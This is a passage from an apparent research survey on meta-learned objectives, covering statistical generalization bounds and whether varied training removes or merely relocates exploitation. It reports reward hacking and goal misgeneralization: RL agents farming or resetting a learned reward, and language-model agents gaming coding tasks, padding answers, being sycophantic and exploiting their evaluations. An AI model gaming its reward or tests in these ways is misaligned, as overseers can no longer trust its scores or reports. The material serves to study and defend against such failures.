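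## What sampling theory guarantees about new tasks

Experiments show how well a defense against overfitting worked on the tasks tested. Statistical learning theory gives a bound on how far a learned objective's average score on new tasks can fall below its meta-training score. The bound depends on assumptions about where the new tasks come from, and it is often too loose to be useful with the number of tasks researchers have.

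### Few tasks and little data

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) introduced the model behind most later work. An environment is a probability distribution over tasks. Meta-training draws *n* tasks independently from it, with *m* examples of each, and future tasks come from the same distribution. In Baxter's version, the outer loop chooses the set of functions that the inner learner can use, but the reasoning is similar for a learned objective.

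The training score can mislead for two reasons: the *n* tasks may not represent the environment, and the *m* examples may not represent each task. Baxter proves that the gap is at most ε with probability 1 − δ if there are enough tasks and enough examples per task. The condition on the tasks is

$$n \ge \frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{8C}{\delta}$$

where *C* measures how many meaningfully different options the outer loop has. Extra examples don't reduce the required number of tasks. More tasks do reduce the number of examples needed from each, down to roughly what a learner would need if it already had the right set of functions.

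The second source of error matters mainly when the outer loop scores a learner on the same data it trained on. If the outer loop scores each learner on fresh data or episodes, the score is noisy but unbiased, and the number of tasks alone can limit the gap.

Baxter's theorem covers very general cases, so its constants are large. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.2 with 95% confidence requires about 32,000 tasks, even if the outer loop has only one candidate. A short list of candidates allows a much tighter bound.

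### A bound for 120 candidates

Suppose a designer fixes 120 candidate objectives before drawing any tasks. Each candidate trains one fresh learner on each of *n* tasks, and every score lies between 0 and 1. For a single candidate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its average score Ĵ differs from its expected score *J* by *t* or more:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{J} - J| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

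The probability that this happens to at least one of the 120 candidates is at most 120 times as large, which is called a union bound. Setting 240*e*^(−2*nt*²) equal to 0.05 and solving for *t* gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 4800}{2n}}$$

With 95% confidence, all 120 gaps are at most *t*, so the bound covers whichever candidate has the highest score, including the inflation that comes from selecting it for that score.

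| Number of tasks | Largest gap | Meta-training set of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | MetaGenRL with two environments |
| 15 | 0.53 | LPG |
| 57 | 0.27 | Disco57 |
| 103 | 0.20 | Disco103 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | – |

A gap above 1 is uninformative because the scores can't differ by more than 1. The named methods did not choose from 120 fixed candidates, so the table shows only what that many tasks could support.

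The number of candidates matters less than the number of tasks. With 57 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 120 to a million raises the gap from 0.27 to 0.39. Testing one frozen objective on 57 held-out tasks lowers the gap to 0.18. Halving the gap always takes four times as many tasks.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most widely spread scores possible, so the actual gap is usually smaller than its bound. If a candidate's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average over 57 tasks has a standard error of 0.013.

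The bound applies to the average error over tasks, so the error on some tasks can still be high. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to limit how common such tasks are. If the expected error on a new task is 0.2, up to 40% of new tasks could have an error of 0.5 or more.

### Penalties for moving away from a prior

Most outer loops adjust continuous parameters instead of choosing from a list. LPO, for example, has 1,152 weights, which allow 2^36,864 versions at 32 bits each. With that many versions, the union bound requires about 320,000 tasks to guarantee a gap of at most 0.2. For formulas that fit into 100 bits, it requires about 900 tasks. This favors short formulas in theory, although the experiments described earlier found no general advantage for them.

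PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid counting every version. Before drawing the tasks, the designer chooses a prior *P*, which is a probability distribution over objectives. Meta-training then produces another distribution, *Q*. If we treat tasks as the data points in a standard PAC-Bayes bound by McAllester, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim Q}[J(\eta)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim Q}[\hat{J}(\eta)] - \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

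The outer loop can maximise the right-hand side directly, which makes the distance from the prior a penalty. If *P* is a normal distribution centred on zero and *Q* is one centred on η, both with standard deviation κ, the distance is ‖η‖²/(2κ²). This penalty is the weight decay from the previous section, but the bound also determines its strength, which falls as the number of tasks grows.

If each of LPO's weights moves one standard deviation from the prior, the distance is 576, and bounding the gap at 0.2 takes about 7,350 tasks. That is far fewer than 320,000, but LPO was meta-trained in one environment. The guarantee also applies to objectives drawn from *Q*, so the objective has to work with random noise of size κ added to every weight.

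Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, apply this idea at both levels. Their outer loop learns a prior over the weights of an image classifier, and the inner learner starts from that prior. The designer chooses a hyper-prior 𝒫 over possible priors, and meta-training produces a distribution 𝒬 over them. With *m* examples in every task, the expected error on a new task is at most the average training error plus

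$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{Q}\|\mathcal{P}) + D_i + \ln(2nm/\delta)}{2(m-1)}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{Q}\|\mathcal{P}) + \ln(2n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

where *D_i* is the average distance the learner moves from the learned prior on task *i*. The first term shrinks with more examples per task and the second with more tasks.

In one experiment, each task was to recognise handwritten digits whose labels had been shuffled. After five training tasks with 60,000 images each, the best version of the method had an error of 0.75% on new tasks, compared with 2.27% for learning from scratch. With only one or two training tasks, the learned prior was worse than starting from scratch.

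The bound can't explain this success. With five tasks and 95% confidence, its second term is at least 0.81 even if 𝒬 equals 𝒫, so it was useful as a training objective but not as a guarantee. A looser bound can fail as a training objective too. When Amit and Meir instead minimised the bound from *A PAC-Bayesian bound for Lifelong Learning* (2013), the error on new tasks rose to 83% because the penalties outweighed the training error.

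In *PACOH*, Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020) derive a related bound that is easier to optimise. They compared the resulting method with a similar one that had no penalty in the outer loop. Both used Gaussian processes, which predict a value together with its uncertainty. On calibration data from a Swiss X-ray laser, the error on new tasks was 0.974 without the penalty, 0.376 with it, and 0.876 for a model with no meta-learning. On temperature sensor data, the version without the penalty did slightly better, with an error of 0.058 against 0.065.

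Without the penalty, meta-overfitting on synthetic tasks was clearest with fewer than 100 training tasks. The penalty may not be the only reason PACOH overfits less, since PACOH also learns a set of priors instead of one. For losses between 0 and 1, the setting used in these experiments leaves a gap of at least 0.25 in the bound, no matter how much data there is.

PAC-Bayes bounds can be informative when tasks are plentiful and similar. In *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, Sambharya and Stellato (2024) trained optimizers for families of related problems, such as recovering signals from noisy measurements, by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. The learned optimizers' guaranteed performance was better than the measured performance of the versions without learning. The guarantee covers new problems from the same family and a fixed number of iterations. Informative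 bounds are harder to obtain when tasks differ more. *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations* (2024) reports that earlier PAC-Bayes methods gave uninformative bounds on such tasks, even though their test errors were competitive.

### Where the assumptions fail

**Independent tasks.** Bounds of this kind, including those in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025), usually assume that tasks are independent draws. Games in a benchmark suite don't fit this assumption, because people choose them and they share hardware, software or design conventions. Disco103's training environments come from only three suites, so for predicting performance on a different benchmark, they may be closer to three draws than to 103. With *n* = 3, the gap for 120 candidates is 1.19. Methods such as GROOVE also break the assumption, because they choose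 later tasks according to earlier results. A final test on fresh random draws solves that problem, but only for the distribution that produces the draws.

Sampling theory's guarantees apply only when the tasks met in use come from the same distribution as the training tasks. GREMLIN's normalised score was less than half as high on games designed by people as on unused games from its own generator. Even a million generated games would not have guaranteed anything about its score on games designed by people.

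**The candidates must be fixed in advance.** If a designer adds a 121st candidate after seeing the results, the list depends on the tasks. PAC-Bayes bounds allow *Q* to depend on the tasks, but the prior must still be fixed beforehand. A poor prior makes the bound loose, which is one reason *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (2024) updates its prior as new tasks arrive. The simplest solution is to freeze the winning candidate and calculate a new bound for it alone from held-out tasks.

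If scores range from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the gap is also a hundred times larger, about 27 points with 57 tasks. This matters for Atari, where a few games can have scores far above human level. Clipping the scores limits their range but hides differences above the limit. Sucker and Ochs (*PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms*, 2022) and Rothfuss and colleagues allow unbounded losses, but they need assumptions about how often extreme values occur. Sambharya and Stellato warn that such assumptions can be hard to verify in practice.

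### Learners and horizons are samples too

The same argument works if each draw is a combination of a task, an inner learner and a training horizon. The score then estimates the average over all three, and *n* is the number of independent combinations. If every draw uses the same learner, the bound applies only to that learner, no matter how many tasks are drawn.

How the designer allocates a fixed number of lifetimes also matters. With 120 candidates, 500 lifetimes give a gap of 0.09 if each has a newly drawn task, learner and horizon. Training the same five learners on each of 100 tasks also takes 500 lifetimes, but includes only five draws of the learner. Applying the formula to those five draws gives a gap of 0.92 from the choice of learners alone.

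The designer also needs a distribution to draw from. Choosing one is easy for horizons, as long as the range includes the run lengths that people will use, but harder for learners, because people may later use the objective with architectures and algorithms that don't exist yet.

### Bounds for a different distribution

If scores lie between 0 and 1, a change in the task distribution can lower the expected score by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of tasks. For example, if food is on the left in half of the training tasks and 90% of the deployment tasks, and nothing else changes, the expected score can drop by at most 0.4.

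*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* combines such a shift with the error from having few tasks. It assumes independent training tasks, finite sets of states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ, the return is then at most 1/(1 − γ). Dividing the paper's bound by this maximum gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{J} - J_{\text{new}}\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{2D} + \sqrt{\frac{2I_\eta}{n}} + \sqrt{2I_\phi}$$

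*D* is the KL divergence of the training distribution from the distribution in use. *I*_η is the information that the learned parameters contain about the training tasks, and *I*_φ is the average information that a trained agent contains about its own task, given η. Only the middle term shrinks as *n* grows.

In the food example, *D* is 0.51 and the first term is 1.01, so the bound is useless, even though the score can drop by at most 0.4. If the share of tasks with food on the left changes only from 50% to 55%, the first term is 0.10, twice the largest possible drop.

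The paper also splits *D* into differences in starting states, dynamics and rewards, and multiplies the last two by the number of steps in an episode. If moves always succeed in training but 1% of them fail in use, the bound's first term can reach 1.42 over 100 steps. If 0.1% fail, it can reach 0.45. If moves sometimes fail in training but never in use, the bound is infinite, even though the new tasks may be easier. The paper notes that its divergence terms can be unbounded and gives a separate result for cases where the tasks in use are a subset of the training tasks.

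The last term is an even bigger problem because it makes the bound uninformative for almost any agent that has learned something specific to its task, even with unlimited tasks and no shift. An agent that has learned a single bit about its task, such as which of two doors leads to the goal, has an *I*_φ of 0.69, so the term is 1.18. The term seems to come from the method of proof, since Hoeffding's inequality shows that, for a fixed list of candidates and no shift, the gap shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows. The paper instead interprets the term as a bias that meta-reinforcement learning can't remove.

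The analysis includes no experiments, and these calculations suggest that its bound is rarely tight enough to be useful as a number. Its breakdown of the shift is more useful, because it gives testers a reason to vary starting states, dynamics and rewards separately.

Testing a trained agent in a specific new task gives a much better guarantee for that task. With 1,000 independent episodes and scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between the agent's average test score and its expected score at about 0.04 with 95% confidence, regardless of how the task was chosen. But this guarantee covers only that agent in that task, and the tester must be able to run the task safely before relying on the agent.

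## Whether varied training removes exploitation or moves it

Sampling theory's guarantees assume that new conditions come from the training distribution, but an exploit can depend on something that training never included. One view is that sufficiently varied training removes exploits in general, so this hardly matters. Another is that training removes only the exploits it can expose, and the rest survive in conditions nobody sampled.

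### The two arguments

The argument for removal has four premises:

1. An exploit relies on something particular about a task, a learner or a training length.
2. Where that particular thing is missing, the exploit lowers the score.
3. More varied training increases the share of conditions in which it is missing.
4. Once the losses outweigh the gains, the outer loop selects objectives without the exploit.

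It concludes that only objectives that work for general reasons survive. The argument for relocation also has four premises:

1. The outer loop selects objectives only by their scores in the conditions it samples.
2. Two objectives that lead to the same results in all those conditions get the same score.
3. Some of these pairs lead to different results elsewhere, and one of the two may fail badly.
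4. Adding conditions separates some pairs but leaves others.

It concludes that varied training moves exploitation to the conditions that training leaves out.

The argument that varied training removes exploitation is weakest in its second premise, because an exploit may carry no penalty where it doesn't work. The argument that varied training moves exploitation is harder to fault, but it shows only that some exploits can survive, not that they are common or serious.

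An example in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) shows how two rewards can agree throughout training. An assistant learns a reward from the flights that a user, Alice, has booked. The reward is a weighted sum of scores for price, stops and night travel. Alice's weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she prefers cheap, nonstop, daytime flights. In both training examples, she picks the only nonstop flight. The weights 1, −5 and 2 fit these choices equally well, but they give higher scores to expensive flights at night.

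More examples of the same kind would not correct the mistake. If every list contained one nonstop flight at a price similar to the others, both rewards would still give that flight the highest score. A single list with a cheap daytime flight and an expensive night flight, both nonstop, would distinguish the two rewards.

### When an exploit survives

Suppose an exploit gains *g* points in a share *q* of the training conditions and costs *c* points in the rest. Its effect on the average score is *qg* − (1 − *q*)*c*, so the outer loop favors it when

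$$q > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

| Gain *g* | Cost *c* | The exploit pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

The bonus for moving left is the special case *q* = 1/*n*, because it helps on one task out of *n*.

Varied training lowers *q*, the share of training conditions in which an exploit works. It removes the exploit once *q* falls below the threshold where the exploit's gains equal its losses in the other conditions. If the exploit doesn't lower the score in those other conditions, the threshold is zero and no amount of variety removes it. If *q* itself is zero and attempting the exploit has no effect where it is unavailable, the training score contains no information about it.

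Even below the threshold, the outer loop has to detect that the exploit lowers the average score. With *g* = 1, *c* = 0.1 and *q* = 5%, the drop is only 0.045, which a search would often miss if its scores had a standard error of 0.05.

The condition changes when the learner, rather than the objective, does the exploiting. A learned reward may contain a feature that helps by *v* points in ordinary conditions but loses *d* points wherever the learner can abuse it. If such conditions make up a share *q* of training, the outer loop keeps the feature as long as

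$$q < \frac{v}{v+d}$$

With *q* = 0, training does more than ignore the weakness. It actively selects the feature, because only the benefit affects the score.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Variety helps with some causes of exploitation more than others. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link to the goal:

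| Form | Example with a learned objective | What variety can do |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The winning objective had lucky scores | Reduces the luck by averaging over more runs |
| Extremal | A learner goes beyond the range where the objective worked | Extends the range, up to the edge of what training samples |
| Causal | The objective rewards something that only accompanies success | Helps if the two come apart in some training conditions |
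| Adversarial | A learner finds a new way to collect the reward | Helps if that way is available in training |

Manheim and Garrabrant use a simple model of the regressional form of Goodhart's law, *M* = *G* + noise, where *M* is the measure and *G* is the goal. If *G* and the noise vary equally, on average half of a candidate's lead in *M* comes from the noise. They consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure. Using more tasks and seeds does make it smaller.

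In the extremal form, optimisation leads to a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, an objective tuned on smaller steps failed for the learner with step size 3. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two forms to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal form in language models. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to reward length. Optimising against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better. Training data that included long, uninformative answers would weaken the correlation between length and quality, but more data with the same correlation would not.

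The adversarial form of Goodhart's law includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a story about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A designer rewards an agent according to a measure, and the agent raises it through a cause that was absent or constant when the designer chose the measure. Varied training cannot discourage this if the cause stays constant throughout training.

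The damage from selection also depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, *M* = *G* + error. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, *M* and *G* become negatively correlated among the highest values of *M*, so stronger selection makes the result worse.

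Exploits can produce errors of this kind. Suppose 1,000 candidates have true scores between 0 and 1, and ten worthless ones have an exploit that adds 2 points. Those ten rank highest. If the exploit works in only a tenth of the training conditions, it adds 0.2 points on average, and the good candidates rank above them again. Variety therefore protects well against large exploits that work in only a few of the sampled conditions.

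### A search that never included the exploit

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer tested whether a reward found by search resists an exploit that was absent from the search. Metoyer publicly registered the search procedure and final tests before obtaining any search results.

The agents trained with PPO in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The reward treats four events as relieving needs, much as eating relieves hunger. The events are seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and toggling a door or box. Each need *h_k* starts at 0.5, may grow with time, and falls when its event occurs. The agent receives the task's own reward plus

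$$r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1}), \qquad V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2$$

Every event has a weight, an amount of relief and a refill rate, so the search had twelve parameters to set.

Metoyer evaluated 120 candidates proposed by CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts where it searches, and 120 drawn at random. Each candidate trained three agents on each of two tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. UnlockPickup also involves a key and a door. The score was the agent's average success rate throughout training. The search took 1,560 runs, including ten fresh runs per task for three finalists from each method, and the final tests took another 340.

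All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower on the fresh seeds, with their average falling from 0.69 to 0.56, while all three random-search finalists scored higher, with their average rising from 0.57 to 0.63. Regressional Goodhart predicts a fall when a search selects on three runs per task, but doesn't explain the rise. Metoyer suggests that the fresh seeds may have differed in other ways.

Metoyer then froze the best finalist from each method and trained 20 new agents per task. The held-out task was KeyCorridor, which has several doors. The table gives the average score and the number of agents that solved the task:

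| Reward | KeyCorridor (held out) | DoorKey (in search) | UnlockPickup (in search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by CMA-ES | 0.457 (4 of 20) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Selected by random search | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| Task reward only | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Bonus for new views | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

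On KeyCorridor, the CMA-ES reward beat the three rewards that Metoyer had registered for comparison: the other searched reward, the task reward alone and the bonus for new views. This gives some support to the argument that varied training removes exploitation, because a reward selected on two tasks also helped on a new one.

But the hand-designed reward did much better there. On that task, it responds only to new views, picking up a key and opening the locked door, and its need to open the door keeps growing. The CMA-ES reward responds only to the first door or box of any kind. Metoyer suggests that agents may have used up this reward on an ordinary door before they reached the locked one, but did not test the explanation. On UnlockPickup, where both rewards used general events, the CMA-ES reward did better.

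Metoyer also retrained the CMA-ES reward on DoorKey after changing an action that previously did nothing so that it set all needs to zero, which rewards the agent for relieving them. The average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from all 20 to 4. Agents trained on the task reward alone had scored 0.286, although with different seeds.

### How the reset disrupted learning

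The reward's parameters may explain why the damage was so large. At the start of an episode, relieving the four needs separately gives the agent 0.14 for a new view, 0.16 for a pickup, 0.24 for a drop and 0.10 for a toggle. One reset gives it the total, 0.64, at once. Three of the needs never grow back, so the agent then gets nothing for its first pickup, drop or toggle, and those rewards were supposed to lead it towards the goal.

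An untrained agent would make this mistake almost immediately. If it chooses among its seven actions at random, it has a 79% chance of resetting at least once in ten steps. These early resets would explain a fall to roughly the level of the task reward alone. The presses may account for the rest, since the agent is rewarded for them immediately while the goal is far away.

Near the end of training, the agents pressed the reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random actions. Their behaviour stayed close to random, with an entropy of 1.52 out of a possible 1.95, compared with 0.39 without the reset.

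The reward did not make abandoning the task worthwhile either. Because the rewards for its needs telescope, an agent can collect at most 0.64 from them in an episode. An agent that pressed once and then took a 17-step path to the goal would collect about 1.6 in total. Checking the optimum, as Liesen and colleagues did for synthetic environments, would therefore not have revealed the problem.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), an earlier study of the hand-designed reward, came to the same conclusion. In that study, 71 of 80 agents solved DoorKey without a reset, but only 2 of 80 did with one. On each of the 200 layouts examined, solving the task would still have earned more than an agent could collect without solving it. The reset gave the agents a new way to collect the reward, but they also failed to maximise that reward, so the cobra effect describes only part of this failure.

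This is good evidence that selection gives no automatic protection when *q* = 0. It is weak evidence about wide variety, because the search used only two tasks with a similar series of steps. It also comes from one author, who used small grid worlds and one learning algorithm, and the reset test covered one searched reward on one task.

### Evidence that variety removes exploits

The clearest evidence that varied training removes exploitation comes from agents that learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure, and more randomisation reduced it further.

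The type of variety mattered more than the amount. The original levels already varied a great deal in layout and obstacles, but "go right" and "get the coin" required the same behaviour in all of them.

Langosco and colleagues got less encouraging results in a second experiment, where they placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze and gradually enlarged the region. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

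Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze tasks and varied the share of levels in which the true goal and a simpler substitute led to different places. With ordinary random sampling, such levels had to make up about 10% of the total for agents to learn the true goal in two tasks, and about 1% in the third.

If the substitute has no advantage in the remaining levels, even a tiny share of revealing levels should be enough for a perfect optimiser to avoid it. In practice, the substitute may be easier to learn, which acts like a small gain *g*. By the condition above, a threshold of 10% revealing levels corresponds to a gain one ninth as large as what the substitute loses in a revealing level, and a 1% threshold corresponds to a gain about a hundredth as large.

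Imperfect optimisation has a similar effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training stops within ε of the best average return, an agent with the wrong goal can meet that standard when the share of revealing levels is no more than ε. With returns between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, for example, an agent can fail completely on 2% of the training levels. If such levels make up 90% of those in use, its average return in use can be 0.9 below the best possible.

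These studies trained agents, so their percentages are only a rough guide for learned objectives. They show that varied training can remove a shortcut when enough of the training conditions expose it. DiscoRL's rules transferred to new games, which shows that varied training can also produce broadly useful objectives, but the transfer tests didn't measure whether those rules resist new exploits.

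### Adding known exploits to training

The obvious response to Metoyer's result is to include the reset in the search, and Metoyer recommends including any exploit the designer can anticipate. The second condition gives an idea of how often it would have to appear. On DoorKey, the searched reward scored 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it. The bonus for new views scored 0.603 and has no needs to reset, so its score should be the same either way. An outer loop that could choose either would prefer the bonus only if the reset was available in more than

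$$\frac{0.829 - 0.603}{0.829 - 0.136} \approx 33\%$$

of the training runs. If the only alternative was the task reward alone, the figure would be 78%. A better alternative would lower it. For instance, a reward that scored 0.75 with or without the reset would win from about 11%.

Including an exploit once is therefore not enough if the outer loop maximises the average score. Maximising the worst score would favour the bonus however rare the reset was, but it carries the usual risk that impossible conditions would dominate training.

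The designer can also add a penalty that outweighs the benefit of the exploit. In Metoyer's earlier study, a penalty of 0.01 per reset raised the number of agents that solved the task only from 1 to 3 out of 20. A penalty of 0.1 raised it to 20, though these agents learned more slowly than agents without the reset action. The designer has to know which action to penalize and roughly how much.

Closing known exploits in the environment also works well. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested language-model agents that use tools and found that stricter limits on what they could access, including the evaluation itself, cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without a significant change in task success.

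Varied training leaves any exploit the designer did not think of, or a new version of a known one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four types of exploit in 21 text games and found that a model's tendency to exploit one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. Even within a single type, such as logical bugs, some exploits were much easier to find and use than others.

### Searching for exploits

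The designer can search for conditions in which the current objective fails, instead of listing exploits. In theory, this protects much better than sampling conditions at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best possible worst-case regret loses at most ε under any mixture of the available levels. The agent with the wrong goal in the earlier example would not qualify, because its regret on the revealing levels is 1.

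Their experiments partly support this. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, methods that selected high-regret levels worked when 1% of levels were revealing, while random sampling needed about 10%. The strongest method, which edited levels and used the best possible return for each, worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

Without any revealing levels, the same method failed unless its edits could create them. The guarantee covers only the levels that the search can reach, so exploitation can still move to levels outside that set. The method also depends on good estimates of regret. In one keys-and-chests task, the level-editing method did worse than random sampling when it had to estimate the best return from experience, because agents rarely got a high return on the revealing levels by chance.

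Another option is to train a model to find exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) does this for language models, with a Hacker that exploits rewards and an Auditor that detects the exploits. Of the work covered here, it comes closest to testing on unseen types of exploit. Training only on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also cut the average length of padded answers from 347 to 178 tokens. Training only on length reduced sycophancy from 72% to 42%. However, the method needed separate training data for gaming of coding tasks.

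This suggests that protection can extend to related exploits but not necessarily to very different ones. Training on all three types gave good results on all three, but there was no fourth type to test whether more variety helps with a new one.

Exposing models to exploits can also make them exploit more. Training the Hacker on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming coding tasks from 4% to 28%, and training it on all three types of exploit increased exploitation further. Learned objectives may avoid part of this problem, because meta-training can discard its inner learners and keep only the objective.

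### Widening the distribution

A wider distribution can include unanticipated exploits that a narrow one easily misses. In Metoyer's earlier study, for example, some agents "farmed" the hand-designed reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. In DoorKey, 18 of 20 agents did this when their needs grew quickly. In a version of KeyCorridor, none were still doing it at the end of training, even when their needs grew faster.

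The learning algorithm also mattered. At a somewhat slower growth rate, 27 of 60 DoorKey agents farmed when the algorithm rescaled advantages within each batch, and none of 60 farmed without rescaling. A search that used only KeyCorridor, or only learners without rescaling, would therefore have found little or no evidence that the reward encourages farming.

Testing models only on short tasks can hide exploits in the same way. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, exploitation was rare in tasks with one or two linked steps, increased moderately up to four, and rose sharply at five.

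However, widening the distribution also makes each condition rarer. If meta-training samples 50 kinds of condition equally often and the reset is available in one of them, *q* is 2%. Replacing the vulnerable reward in the DoorKey example takes 33%, so an outer loop that maximises the average would still select the vulnerable reward. Wide sampling therefore works best for finding failures, which the designer can then sample more often or give more weight.

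Varying one part of training more widely may also leave another part constant. For example, GREMLIN's random games all had four actions, so generating more of them would not have introduced a fifth action that resets the reward.

### Checking after deployment

No training distribution covers everything, so the designer can keep testing the objective while people use it, which at least samples the conditions that matter. If an exploit affected 1% of training runs, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs would be about 5%. After 300 clean runs, the designer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, provided that conditions stay the same.

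But optimizing the objective can change those conditions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* warns that tests can miss nonlinear effects that appear only once an algorithm starts modifying its environment. Running the algorithm for longer can be enough to change the conditions, and *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a case where the longer run was the only change made.

The designer also has to monitor more than the learned reward. In Metoyer's reset test, agents collected slightly more of the learned reward per episode with the reset than without it (0.637 against 0.592), while their success collapsed. A designer who monitored only the learned reward would have seen a small improvement and missed the failure, which was visible in the task success rate and in the agents' nearly random behaviour.

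Often the designer's measure is not available after deployment, for example because a person must judge each result. *CoinRun* (2023) addresses this problem with an agent called ACE, which continued to learn on levels with the coin in new places, without reward information. The paper reports that ACE learned the correct goal. An ordinary agent reached the coin in 59% of such levels, but a baseline that only cycled between moves to the right did almost as well.

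The equivalent for a learned objective would be to add new conditions to meta-training as people encounter them. This raises *q* above zero, but for an unforeseen failure, usually only after it has happened at least once. That is reasonable for a slow image classifier but a poor approach where a single failure is unacceptable.

### The missing experiment

None of the studies here varies how diverse the meta-training is and then tests the resulting objectives on exploits excluded from that training. Metoyer held out an exploit but used only two training tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how often training exposed a wrong goal, but not how many kinds of exploit it included.

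Metoyer's method would be a good starting point because it needs little computation. The 1,560 search runs cost about $22, or 1.4 cents each. A researcher could search for rewards on 2, 8 and 32 tasks, with 32 runs per candidate each time, so that only the variety of tasks changes. With 120 candidates per search and five searches for each number of tasks, this would take 57,600 runs and cost roughly $830 if the new tasks were as small as DoorKey. Some of the search tasks would contain known exploits, such as farming, while other exploits, such as the reset, would appear only in the final test.

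If the damage from the held-out exploits fell as the number of tasks grew, varied training would be producing rewards that resist exploitation more generally. If only the damage from the included exploits fell, the relocation argument would hold for this kind of reward. The researcher should repeat the test with several unrelated held-out exploits, because a reward could resist one by chance.
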